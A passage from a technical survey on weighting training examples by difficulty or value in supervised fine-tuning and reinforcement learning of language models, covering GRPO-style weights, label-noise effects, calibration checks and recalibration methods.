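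They compared this rule with choosing the examples with the highest loss and with choosing at random. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Data | Highest loss | Random | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of picture) | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels randomized | 28 | 85 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of picture) | 42 | 54 | 61 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels randomized | 4 | 50 | 60 |
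| Clothing photographs from the web | 65 | 70 | 72 |
| Grammar judgments | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 87 | 90 | 92 |

On clean CIFAR-10, choosing the hardest examples, those with the highest loss, beat choosing at random by 3 points. With one label in ten randomized, the same method did 57 points worse than random. It also did worse than random on clean CIFAR-100, so label errors are not its only problem.

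Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, work out when keeping the hardest examples is worse than picking at random, based on how often a score ranks a mislabeled example above a correctly labeled one. If a developer keeps a quarter of the data and this happens at least 81.25% of the time, the kept quarter contains at least as many errors as a random quarter. In a test with 25% wrong labels, the loss-based scores they measured ranked the mislabeled example higher 93% to 98% of the time, and 77% to 87% of the kept labels were wrong.

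Their own scores need no separate clean data. They briefly train three small networks and rank every example by its loss under each. A mislabeled example is hard for every network, while the rank of a correctly labeled example near the boundary between classes varies. One score is r(1 − r), where r is the example's average rank on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. This score is 0.25 for an example in the middle and about 0.02 for one at 0.98.

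The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on 25% of the data. The errors in the 25% column are on the examples with the largest gradients.

| Quarter kept | No errors added | 10% wrong | 25% wrong | Wrong labels kept, last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 25% |
| Hardest | 83.6 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 87% |
| Cleanest (by margin during training) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 0.1% |
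| Highest r(1 − r) | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 4% |

The cleanest quarter in the third row is mostly easy examples and gives lower accuracy than the middle of the range, so avoiding errors is not enough. The rule in the fourth row lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on the clean data, and the margin rule beat it by 10 points on a version of CIFAR-10 in which people had mislabeled 40% of the images. All these tests used image classifiers.

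Moturu and colleagues' method, LiLAW, keeps every example and adjusts its weight during training. Each weight is the sum of three terms, one largest for easy examples, one for moderate and one for hard. LiLAW tunes one parameter in each term on held-out data, which may contain errors. Across ten sets of medical images, the median gain in accuracy was about 0.6 points with no added noise and 2.4 points with half the labels randomized. On CIFAR-100, LiLAW lowered accuracy by 0.01 points with clean labels and raised it by 1.35 points with half of them randomized.

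These gains do not show that favoring hard examples is safe. Using only the term for hard examples lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.2 points with clean labels and 0.7 with noisy ones. The full formula also keeps the weights close together. At its default starting settings, an example whose label has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 1.3. An example whose label has a probability of 0.02, while the model gives another answer 0.9, gets about 1.8. The second example, a likely labeling error, counts 1.4 times as much as the first, compared with 45 times under exp(loss).

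No score can fully separate mislabeled examples from rare but useful ones. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that where examples are few and their labels disagree, no one can tell from the data alone whether a label is wrong or the example is an exception. Such exceptions can account for the last few points of accuracy in the best classifiers.

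### When the value lies elsewhere

An example can be learnable without being valuable. Mindermann and colleagues score each example by how much it would help on data with the same mix as the held-out set. Examples from an easy, valuable task score near zero once the model has learned the task, and examples from a rare task may score low because the reference model has seen few like them. Mindermann and colleagues warn that their method could therefore neglect minority groups.

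Suppose a model handles 100 record-copying tasks worth $100 each and 100 competition problems worth $5 each. It gets 95 copying tasks and 30 competition problems right, for a total value of $9,650. After fine-tuning with extra weight on hard examples, it gets 93 copying tasks and 40 competition problems right. Average accuracy rises from 62.5% to 66.5%, but total value falls to $9,500.

When the valuable tasks are hard, extra weight on hard examples helps only if the tasks and examples are hard in the same way. A developer who wants better summaries of disorganized medical notes gains little from a weight that mostly favors competition maths. In experiments by Kordi and colleagues, gains shrank as test questions became less similar to the training questions, even within one set of questions with the same subject and format.

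## How does reinforcement learning weight tasks by difficulty?

The most common algorithm for reinforcement learning with checkable answers weights tasks by difficulty automatically, whereas in SFT the developer chooses whether to do so.

In this kind of training, the model writes its own answers to a task. A program checks each one, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on code. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Most developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, or a variant of it.

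### The weight hidden in GRPO

For each task, GRPO samples a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and gives each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mean reward p is the group's solve rate. GRPO subtracts p from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The result, called the advantage, multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of every token in that answer, so it acts as an importance weight that can be negative.

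A right answer gets (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which simplifies to √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong answer gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A share p of the answers is right, so the average size of the advantage, ignoring its sign, is

p × √((1 − p)/p) + (1 − p) × √(p/(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p))

If six of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so the average absolute value is 0.87. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for the group's total. The last column of the table shows the average for Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation.

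| Solve rate | GRPO, 2√(p(1 − p)) | Without the division, 2p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

Although nobody supplied value labels, a task the model solves half the time has five times the total weight of one it solves 99% of the time, so a task's weight depends on the model.

In the table, GRPO gives little weight to hard and easy tasks, but training purely for accuracy gives them even less. Dr. GRPO directly raises the average solve rate, and its values are small at the extremes because a solve rate near 0 or 1 changes little with each update. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the gradient of each task's solve rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). That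 importance weight is 2.0 at a solve rate of 50% and 3.3 at 10% or 90%.

In the earlier payment example, the model failed on 2% of payment orders and 60% of accounting-history questions, but its errors cost more on average per order than per question. GRPO gives the payment orders a total weight of 0.28 and the history questions 0.98.

### More weight on the hardest tasks

GRPO learns nothing directly from a task when every sampled answer is wrong. Heckel and colleagues tested three weights that favor hard tasks. If p is the solve rate, the total weight is 1 − p for the first and √(1 − p) for the second. The third is constant below a solve rate of 50% and matches GRPO's weight above it. All three also make the sampled answers less likely when all of them are wrong.

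They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target value. It started at about 2.5% accuracy. With GRPO and two other weights that treat easy and hard tasks alike, accuracy leveled off at about 74%. With the weights that favor hard tasks, it reached about 80%. On grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B started at 1.3%, and the flat weight slightly beat GRPO. The researchers gave zero weight to tasks where the model had produced no right answers for the first 50 or 100 steps of training, because those tasks would otherwise have dominated the early updates.

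The benefit disappeared when the model was already competent. Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned model, started at 38% on competition maths and finished between 53% and 56% regardless of the weight. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model also showed no difference. Developers often run SFT before reinforcement learning, so these two tests are closer to common practice.

Heckel and colleagues' theory accounts for both results. In an idealized model that can shift probability freely between right and wrong answers, the solve rate p rises at a speed proportional to p(1 − p)ω(p), where ω is the importance weight. If the integral of ω from the starting solve rate to the target is fixed, the model reaches the target in the fewest updates when ω is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is GRPO's weight. But at low solve rates most groups contain no right answer, and the number of samples needed to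 find one grows as 1/p. Accounting for these samples changes the best ω to 1/(p√(1 − p)), which makes the total weight, p(1 − p)ω, equal to √(1 − p). The theory treats each task separately, so it leaves out any effect that learning one task has on another.

Yu and colleagues found that the best weight depended on the test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition maths with GRPO, multiplying the advantages by either 1/√p, to favor hard tasks, or 1/√(1 − p), to favor easy ones. The hard-task weight did best on AIME 2025, a difficult US school contest. With one attempt per problem, the easy-task weight was slightly ahead on two easier tests.

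*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided by the number of right answers instead of the standard deviation, which also favors hard tasks. Accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher than with GRPO's weight on three maths tests and nearly the same on a fourth, but on AIME 2024 it fell from 35.4% to 28.8%. The training also rewarded short answers, and answers to the AIME problems became almost 40% shorter, so the weight may not have caused the drop.

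### The learnable middle

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, argue that both extremes waste effort. More training on a solved task mostly makes the model more confident, while on a very hard task the model rarely produces a right answer to learn from. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies GRPO's advantages by

c × 4p(1 − p)

where c is the model's typical token probability on the task's answers. At equal confidence, a task solved 90% of the time keeps only 22% of the total weight of one solved half the time, compared with 60% under GRPO.

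CoDaPO also picks the 4 highest-weighted tasks in each batch of 16 and samples four new groups of answers for each. If a task has a solve rate of 1%, a group of eight answers contains a right one 8% of the time, and at least one of four groups does 28% of the time. But such a task has a factor of only 0.04c, so it would rarely be among the four chosen. The extra sampling mostly helps tasks that the model already solves fairly often.

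Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 41.3% across seven maths tests after training with CoDaPO, compared with 39.1% after the same number of GRPO steps. The gain was 2.1 points for the 7B version and 1.6 points for a small Llama model. Although trained only on maths, the 1.5B model also did better in other subjects, scoring 24.5% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 19.7% after GRPO, and 50.6% on short programming tasks, compared with 34.8%.

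Those gains come from the whole method, which includes extra sampling as well as the weights. GRPO averaged 30.4% on three maths tests, 31.5% with the weights, and 32.8% with both the weights and the extra sampling. Zhou and colleagues also compared four shapes for the difficulty factor, all multiplied by c.

| Tasks the difficulty factor favors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard | 31.14% |
| Easy | 31.74% |
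| Both extremes | 30.17% |
| Middle | 31.98% |

Middle-difficulty tasks are best, but only 0.24 points ahead of easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues report 31.53% for the same combination of factors in another comparison, so this lead may be due to chance.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) studied larger models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on programming and maths. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k mostly reflects tasks the model solves easily when k is small, and also reflects tasks it rarely solves when k is large. On a set of programming problems, pass@100 was highest when the weights peaked at solve rates between 25% and 40%.

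They explain this with a model of how solve rates move during training:

log-odds after = shift + stretch × log-odds before + noise

The shift is an improvement that all tasks share. If the stretch is above 1, easy tasks gain more than hard ones. In a run that trained a 35-billion-parameter model on software repairs with Dr. GRPO, the fitted stretch was 1.23. With that stretch and a shift of 1, a task that started at 10% would rise to 15%, and one that started at 90% would rise to 98%. With the same shift and a stretch of 1, they would reach 23% and 96%. Weights that favored harder tasks kept the stretch near or below 1.

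Most of the improvement in that run was transfer from other tasks. The model's accuracy rose from 44% to 77% on repairs it had never trained on, and from 44% to 74% on those it had. If most tasks improve through what the model learns from other tasks, a task's own weight matters less than its contribution to shared skills, which none of these weights measures.

Decugis and colleagues also see a drawback to favoring hard tasks. The training signal from a hard task depends on very few correct answers, and tasks that remain unsolved late in training are often faulty or beyond the model's ability. A weight that keeps rising with difficulty is largest for these tasks, as it is for mislabeled examples in SFT.

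### Tasks the model already solves

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with 16 answers per problem. Late in training, the model got all 16 answers right on about a quarter of the problems, so these "mastered" problems had no weight. When they retested the mastered problems after one more update, accuracy had fallen to about 95%, which they attribute to forgetting.

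Some of the apparent decline on problems the model had always solved is probably a selection effect. A problem with a true solve rate of 95% has a 44% chance of producing 16 right answers in 16 attempts, and will then seem to get worse on the next test. If true solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, problems with 16 right answers would average 94% on a second test of an unchanged model. Real solve rates cluster near the extremes, which makes this effect smaller.

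MCPO has two parts. The first keeps the total weight constant for solve rates between 50% and 100%, where GRPO's weight would fall. The second applies only to mastered problems and penalizes updates that noticeably change the probabilities of their answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over eight attempts per problem. The baseline is DAPO, a GRPO variant that weights difficulty the same way GRPO does.

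| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.0% | 30.8% | 84.4% |
| New weight only | 40.4% | 31.7% | 84.1% |
| Penalty only | 44.2% | 33.8% | 86.3% |
| Both (MCPO) | 44.6% | 33.3% | 86.6% |

These tests are small, with 30 problems in each AIME and 40 in the AMC. Out of 800 answers, the new weight alone produced two more correct ones than DAPO, and the penalty alone produced 23 more. Adding the weight to the penalty raised the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem within eight attempts from 68% to 70%. The results are good evidence for protecting mastered tasks from change but weak evidence for giving solved tasks more weight.

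### Opposite schedules

If the best weight depends on how good the model is, a fixed weight cannot be right throughout training. Yu et al. and Decugis et al. both reached this conclusion, but their schedules change the weights in opposite directions.

Yu and colleagues saw that the easy-task weight improved the model fastest early in training, but the hard-task weight did better later. Their method, A-GRAE, therefore blends the two and shifts toward hard tasks as the batch's average solve rate rises. Decugis and colleagues argue that hard tasks are worth training on early, while the model can still learn to solve them, and that any that remain late in training will probably never be solved. Their method, FADE, puts the most weight on tasks at the current average solve rate. The table shows the solve rate at which each method's total weight peaks, calculated from its formula.

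| Average solve rate in training | Peak under A-GRAE | Peak under FADE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 6% | 80% |

A-GRAE raised GRPO's accuracy on competition maths from 76.5% to 78.3%, and FADE beat the best fixed weights at every k on programming problems. But both methods also change the balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones, and the researchers used different models and tasks, so these gains do not show which direction is better.

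### Solve rates from a few samples

All these methods estimate the solve rate from a handful of answers. If the true rate is 30%, a group of eight answers has exactly one right about 20% of the time and exactly four right about 14% of the time. If the importance weight is one divided by the estimated solve rate, the task gets a weight of 8 with one right answer and 2 with four, so chance alone can change its weight by a factor of four.

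Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, that training learns only from mixed groups, because groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing. For a task with a true solve rate of 10%, 43% of groups of eight answers are all wrong. The remaining groups have an average solve rate of 17.6%, so the model looks better at the task than it is, and right answers seem less unusual than they are. On easy tasks, the model looks worse than it is. Yang and colleagues prove that this error is zero at a solve rate of 50% and grows as the rate moves away from 50%, at least near that point.

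This bias exists only within mixed groups, as they acknowledge. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update for groups of eight is 7/8 of the exact one at every difficulty, if the average includes groups that contribute nothing. A slightly higher learning rate would correct this.

Dividing by the standard deviation does weight tasks differently by difficulty. In the payment example, 85% of groups of eight would be entirely correct and get no weight, so their average total weight falls from 0.28 to 0.10. The history questions keep 0.90, which would give them nine times the weight of the payment orders instead of 3.5 times.

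Yang and colleagues' remedy compares each group's solve rate with a running average for the whole model. On tasks that are harder than average, it gives right answers more weight and wrong ones less, and on easier tasks it does the reverse. If one of eight answers is right and the running average is 50%, the right answer counts 1.45 times as much as it otherwise would. Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 46.5% to 48.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6% to 52.5% for an 8-billion one. On one test, the 4-billion model gained 3.4 points on the hardest problems and about zero on the rest. Since the average update was not biased by difficulty to begin with, the gain may come from favoring hard tasks rather than correcting an error.

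Another approach is to pool information across tasks. In *BV-Blend*, Chang, Wu and Chang (2026) group tasks by similarity of meaning and keep a running average reward for each group. They blend this average with the result from the current answers, giving the average more weight when it is less uncertain. When all the current answers to a task are wrong, they then get negative advantages instead of zero. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy was 51.7% on maths tests, compared with 45.5% for GRPO, and 64.1% on three tests of science and general knowledge, compared with 57.3%. Pooling can mislead, because tasks on similar subjects may differ greatly in difficulty. Separate running estimates for each task can instead lag behind a model that is still changing, as *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) points out.

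### What the weights do to calibration

Zhou and colleagues tracked the probabilities that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave to the tokens of its own answers during GRPO training. By step 240, they were close to 100% for right and wrong answers alike, so they no longer distinguished the two. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence in a final answer, since a model can be sure of each next word and still reach different answers on different attempts. CoDaPO's factor c gives more weight to tasks on which the model is already confident, and the method is not meant to stop wrong answers from getting such high probabilities.

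The weights should also affect the probabilities of final answers. Suppose the model cannot tell apart a set of questions, of which 60% have the answer A and 40% have B, and it answers A with probability q. Its solve rate is q on the first group and 1 − q on the second. If each task's solve rate has importance weight c(p), where c is now a function of the solve rate, training settles where

0.6 × c(q) = 0.4 × c(1 − q)

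or moves q to 1 if the left side is always larger.

| Training | Importance weight c(p) | Learned probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 1 |
| Heckel and colleagues, total weight √(1 − p) | 1/(p√(1 − p)) | 0.69 |
| Heckel and colleagues, total weight 1 − p | 1/p | 0.60 |
| Decugis and colleagues, peak at 33% | 1 − p | 0.60 |

Training for accuracy makes the model always give the likelier answer, as DFT does in SFT. GRPO's weight does not prevent this, because it gives solve rates of q and 1 − q the same weight. The weights c(p) = 1/p and c(p) = 1 − p make the model give each answer as often as it is correct. With the first, training maximizes the average logarithm of the solve rate, which minimizes log loss, and with the second it minimizes the Brier score. Weights that favor hard examples can distort probabilities in SFT, but in reinforcement learning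 they can correct them, because plain accuracy is not a proper scoring rule.

This calculation assumes exact solve rates. Decugis and colleagues give the objective that the 1/p weight optimizes when the solve rate is estimated from a finite group of answers and groups with no correct answers contribute nothing. With groups of eight answers, the importance weight becomes (1 − (1 − p)⁷)/p, which is close to 1/p at high solve rates but never exceeds 7. In the example, the model would learn 0.61 instead of 0.60. But if B were the right answer for fewer than one question in eight, the model would stop giving it.

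## How can the distortion be detected and reduced?

A model can be calibrated on average but badly miscalibrated on the questions that matter most, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example using a score that estimates the chance that an answer from Qwen3-8B is right. Among computer-security questions scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. But where the reasoning the model wrote before answering considered several plausible answers, the average score was 75.6% and only 50.0% of the answers were right. For the rest, the average score was 76.4% and 90.6% were right. These percentages fit 17 right answers out of 34 and 48 out of 53, so neither accuracy is precise, but the 41-point gap is too large to attribute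 to chance.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies within each of a chosen list of possibly overlapping groups. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a more general definition, which multiplies the gap between outcome and probability by a function of the example before averaging. A function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it checks calibration within that group. If the function is proportional to each example's dollar value, the definition checks whether the model is overconfident when answers are weighted by the money at stake instead of counted equally.

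This check should not use the training weights. Nakkiran and colleagues extended the link between low loss and calibration to whole answers, but the link holds only for the mix of examples that the loss counts. At best, weighted training therefore produces a model that is calibrated when each test example counts in proportion to its weight, so a developer who reuses the training weights in the test will miss the distortion.

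For difficulty weights, the groups to check are the four combinations of difficulty (hard or easy) and value (high or low). Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and a question counts as "hard" if the original model often failed it.

| Group | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, valuable | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Hard, trivial | 300 | 240 | 80% |
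| Easy, valuable | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Easy, trivial | 400 | 340 | 85% |

The model is right 80% of the time on both hard and easy questions, so a check by difficulty alone reveals no problem. But the model is 20 points overconfident on easy, valuable questions, which a difficulty proxy weights too lightly. If a valuable answer counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the value-weighted accuracy is 75%.

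Some definitions allow larger errors in small groups. Fedorova and colleagues accept a group if its average squared gap is below a tolerance divided by the group's share of the data. A tolerance that allows a 7-point gap across the whole data set allows a 22-point gap in a group one-tenth the size, so the easy, valuable questions would pass. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also computes each group's error relative to its own size and reports the worst group. Results for small groups are noisy, though. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of 4 points, which rises to about 13 points in each bin if the developer sorts the answers into ten confidence bins.

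Calibration can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the weights. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3's average calibration error is 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. A developer should therefore compare each group's calibration in the weighted and unweighted models before blaming the weights.

Some miscalibrated groups of questions don't match any recorded label. To find them, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, train a small network that places questions with similar calibration errors close together, then average the errors among neighbors. A penalty keeps the network from isolating each question and fitting only noise. They tested the method on 12 base models and four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the worst region's calibration error was at least 6 points above the overall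 figure, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average.

### A four-way comparison

Finding a distorted group does not tell a developer what caused the distortion. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, and a proxy may also put the weight in the wrong places. Training four copies of the same model on the same examples separates these effects:

- Uniform weights, as the baseline.
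- Weights equal to audited values, meaning value labels that experts have checked.
- The proxy weights.
- The proxy weights shuffled at random among the examples.

Shuffling the weights keeps their spread, so the effective sample size is the same as with the proxy, but it removes any connection between weight and example. It also makes the average weight about the same for every answer, so the shuffled copy should not show the shift that answer-dependent weights cause. If the proxy copy is less well calibrated than the shuffled copy, the cause is how the proxy assigns weights to examples.

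Suppose the four copies have the following value-weighted accuracy on a test set with audited values.

| Training weights | Value-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 70% |
| Audited values | 75% |
| Proxy | 71% |
| Shuffled proxy | 68% |

The proxy is more useful than its one-point gain over uniform weights suggests. Uniform weights scored 70%, a shuffled copy of the proxy weights scored 68%, and the proxy weights scored 71%. Making the weights unequal therefore lowered the score by 2 points, and assigning them by the proxy raised it by 3. Milder weights might keep most of that gain with a smaller loss. If the shuffled copy had also scored 71%, the proxy would contain no useful information about value.

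For a fair comparison, each set of weights should have the same average, because larger weights otherwise act like a higher learning rate. All four copies should also stop at the same epoch. Differences of a point or two can easily occur by chance, so each copy needs several random seeds, and the shuffled one needs several shuffles. If there are only a few possible answers, a fifth copy is useful, with weights shuffled only among examples that share an answer. This keeps each answer's average weight, so it retains the shift in probabilities but removes any emphasis on particular questions.

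None of the fine-tuning experiments described so far trains one copy of a model on audited values and another on a proxy for them, so they cannot show how much harm a poor proxy does in a language model. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues compared weights from the original model with weights from the model in training. With four rules for selecting tokens, the original model's signal gave 1.9 to 3.3 points higher average accuracy on medical questions. The source of a weight clearly matters, but their comparison includes neither value labels nor shuffled weights.

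### Auditing a random sample

If a developer can account for how much each error matters when acting on the model's probabilities, training with uniform weights avoids the problem. Developers who still want to weight training by value can improve the proxy by auditing a random sample of examples. They pay experts to value the sampled examples, then fit a model that predicts value from the proxy, the difficulty and any other recorded data. The predictions replace the proxy weights on the remaining examples. The sample has to be random because tasks that already have prices may not be typical.

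Suppose the audit covers 500 examples, with a predicted price and a failure rate for each. Examples with a high predicted price are worth $40 on average if they are hard and $36 if they are easy, while those with a low predicted price are worth $5 and $4, respectively. Difficulty adds little information about value once the predicted price is known, and weights based on failure rates would have been badly wrong. If one of these groups contains 50 audited examples and the standard deviation of their values is twice the average, the standard error is about 28% of the average.

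The audit does not capture differences within a group. Suppose half the examples in every group are worth $10 and half are worth $30, and all of them get a weight of 20. In the bound by van der Laan, the error e is then at least 0.45, just under the limit of 0.5. Auditing more examples would not lower this error, but a better predictor of value would.

Estimating the weights on separate data, as van der Laan recommends, leaves fewer examples for training. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into, say, five parts and estimating the weights for each part from the other four. Every example can then be used for both weight estimation and training, while its own weight comes from an estimator fitted without it.

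A further step makes training less sensitive to errors in the weights. Van der Laan describes losses with an added correction term that cancels the main effect of those errors. With a random audit, the correction is simple. Each example gets its predicted value, and each audited one also gets

(audited value − predicted value) / probability of an audit

Suppose the prediction is $20, the true value is $50 and one example in ten is audited. An audited example then has a weight of 20 + 30/0.1 = 320, and an unaudited one has a weight of 20. The average weight is 0.1 × 320 + 0.9 × 20 = 50, and it equals the true value however bad the prediction is. But the weights are very uneven, and they can also be negative. If the true value were $10, an audited example would have a weight of −80. Training would then push the model to get that example wrong, and the log loss could fall without limit. Auditing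 a larger share of the data reduces both problems.

Van der Laan's results are mathematical and include no test on language models. Cross-fitted value weights and this correction both lack the experimental support that the methods below have.

### Clipping and tempering

Clipping caps weights at a maximum, and tempering raises them to a power below 1, such as 0.5. In the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, clipping at 3 raises the effective sample size from 331 to 800.

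Tempering needs a rule for choosing the power. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), an astronomy paper that weights its test results, uses a power of about 0.36 to keep the effective sample size at 30% of the test set. The same rule can set training weights. In the example above, keeping the effective sample size at 500 requires a power of 0.78, which lowers the large weights from 10 to 6.

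Both methods also reduce the shift in probabilities from answer-dependent weights. In the yes/no example, taking the square root of the 3-to-1 weights halves the shift in log-odds, so the model learns a probability of 0.20 instead of 0.125 when the true probability is 0.3. But if a proxy favors the wrong examples, the milder weights still favor them.

Clipping also adds a bias toward equal weights. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) studies weights that correct for a difference between the model that wrote some text and the model learning from it. If training clips these weights to between 1 − c and 1 + c, the bias is at most proportional to the average amount by which the weights fall outside that range. Clipping does not help when the weights already lie within the range. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found this for weights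 that help to estimate how well a decision rule would have worked. Its weights already had an upper limit, so a cap of 10 or 50 did not change the average error. A cap of 5 raised the error slightly, and the 99th percentile rose from 0.078 to 0.085.

There is some evidence that, in language models, the noise from importance weights can matter more than the bias from leaving them out. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trained models on answers they had improved after reading feedback. Training without importance weights was consistently more stable and gave better final results than training with full or clipped weights. Those weights corrected for how the text was produced, not for its value, so weighting by a good value label might still be worth the extra noise.

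### Anchoring to the original model

Instead of changing the weights, a developer can limit how far the model moves. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add a penalty to DFT, which weights tokens by their current probability:

loss = DFT loss + λ × KL(original model, model in training)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DFT alone pushes the most common token in the data toward a probability of 1. The penalty stops this, but the probability at which it stops depends on the original model. In the earlier example, token A comes next in 60% of the data. The table shows the probability of A that minimizes the combined loss.

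| λ | Original model gives A 0.5 | Original model gives A 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

No single λ gives 0.6 in both columns. A weak anchor leaves the model overconfident, and a strong one keeps its probability close to the original even when the data contradict it. Anchoring therefore reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

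Zhu and colleagues report that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with the anchored method (λ = 0.05) on 10,000 medical exam questions raised its average score on three medical tests from 31.4% to 42.0%. Ordinary SFT reached 33.4% and DFT 29.2%. Another table in the paper lists DFT's average as 26.0%, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Ordinary SFT with the same kind of penalty scored 31.0%, so the anchor was little use without the weights. On maths, the anchored method beat DFT by 4.5 points with 100,000 training examples but fell half a point behind with 30,000.

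Wang and colleagues independently tested the same method on maths. Its average accuracy matched DFT's at 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and was 35.0% against DFT's 36.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base. But the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was higher than with DFT, by 7 points for the first model and 5 points for the second. This suggests that the anchored models' answers were more varied, as one would expect if the penalty reduced sharpening. Using weights from the frozen original model, with no penalty, raised this share further, to 68.6% and 63.8%, compared with 60.9% and 62.3% for anchoring.

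The penalty needs the original model's predictions during training. For Llama-2-7B, this raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes and training time by 24%. A version that trains only a small set of added parameters used 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5%. Frozen weights use fewer computing resources because the developer can compute one number per token in advance.

Anchoring has also been used at very large scale. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer used it to fine-tune a model with 744 billion parameters. In trials on another base model, Writer compared λ = 0.1 with λ = 0.02 and chose the stronger anchor with a lower learning rate. The finished model beat Writer's previous default on all six benchmarks, but it also had a different base model, so it is unclear how much the anchor contributed.

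*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes a moving anchor. At each stage, the method sets a target partway between the current model and a model already trained with ordinary SFT, then trains toward that target. This keeps each step small without tying the model to its starting point.

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy and distance from the original model, and Du and colleagues measured benchmark scores. Neither group compared confidence with accuracy, so their experiments did not test how anchoring affects calibration. Some calibration results do exist for FINCH, which slows learning when the loss is high and leaves the weights equal.

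### Recalibration after training

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities using new examples with known answers. Developers can use the inverse formula when they know the average weights, but they more often use temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one number, T, chosen to fit the new examples.

Temperature scaling divides all log-odds by the same positive number, T, which cannot undo the shift from answer-dependent weights. The 3-to-1 weights turned a true probability of 0.3 into 0.125, which T = 2.3 would correct. But they also turned 0.9 into 0.75, which needs T = 0.5, and T = 2.3 would lower it further to 0.62. They turned 0.5 into 0.25, which no T can correct, because dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability to 0.5 or across it.

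More flexible curves, such as isotonic regression, can fix a shift that is the same for all questions, but not one that differs between groups. Suppose "no" has three times the weight of "yes" in group A, and "yes" has three times the weight of "no" in group B. A learned probability of 0.25 then corresponds to a true probability of 0.5 in A and 0.1 in B. If the two groups are equally common among predictions of 0.25, the best single curve turns 0.25 into 0.3, which is wrong for both.

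In tests on 48 pairs of models and benchmarks, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but gave inconsistent results in the miscalibrated regions and often worsened calibration on questions where it was already good. A correction based on the average error among similar questions improved calibration in both the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening it elsewhere.

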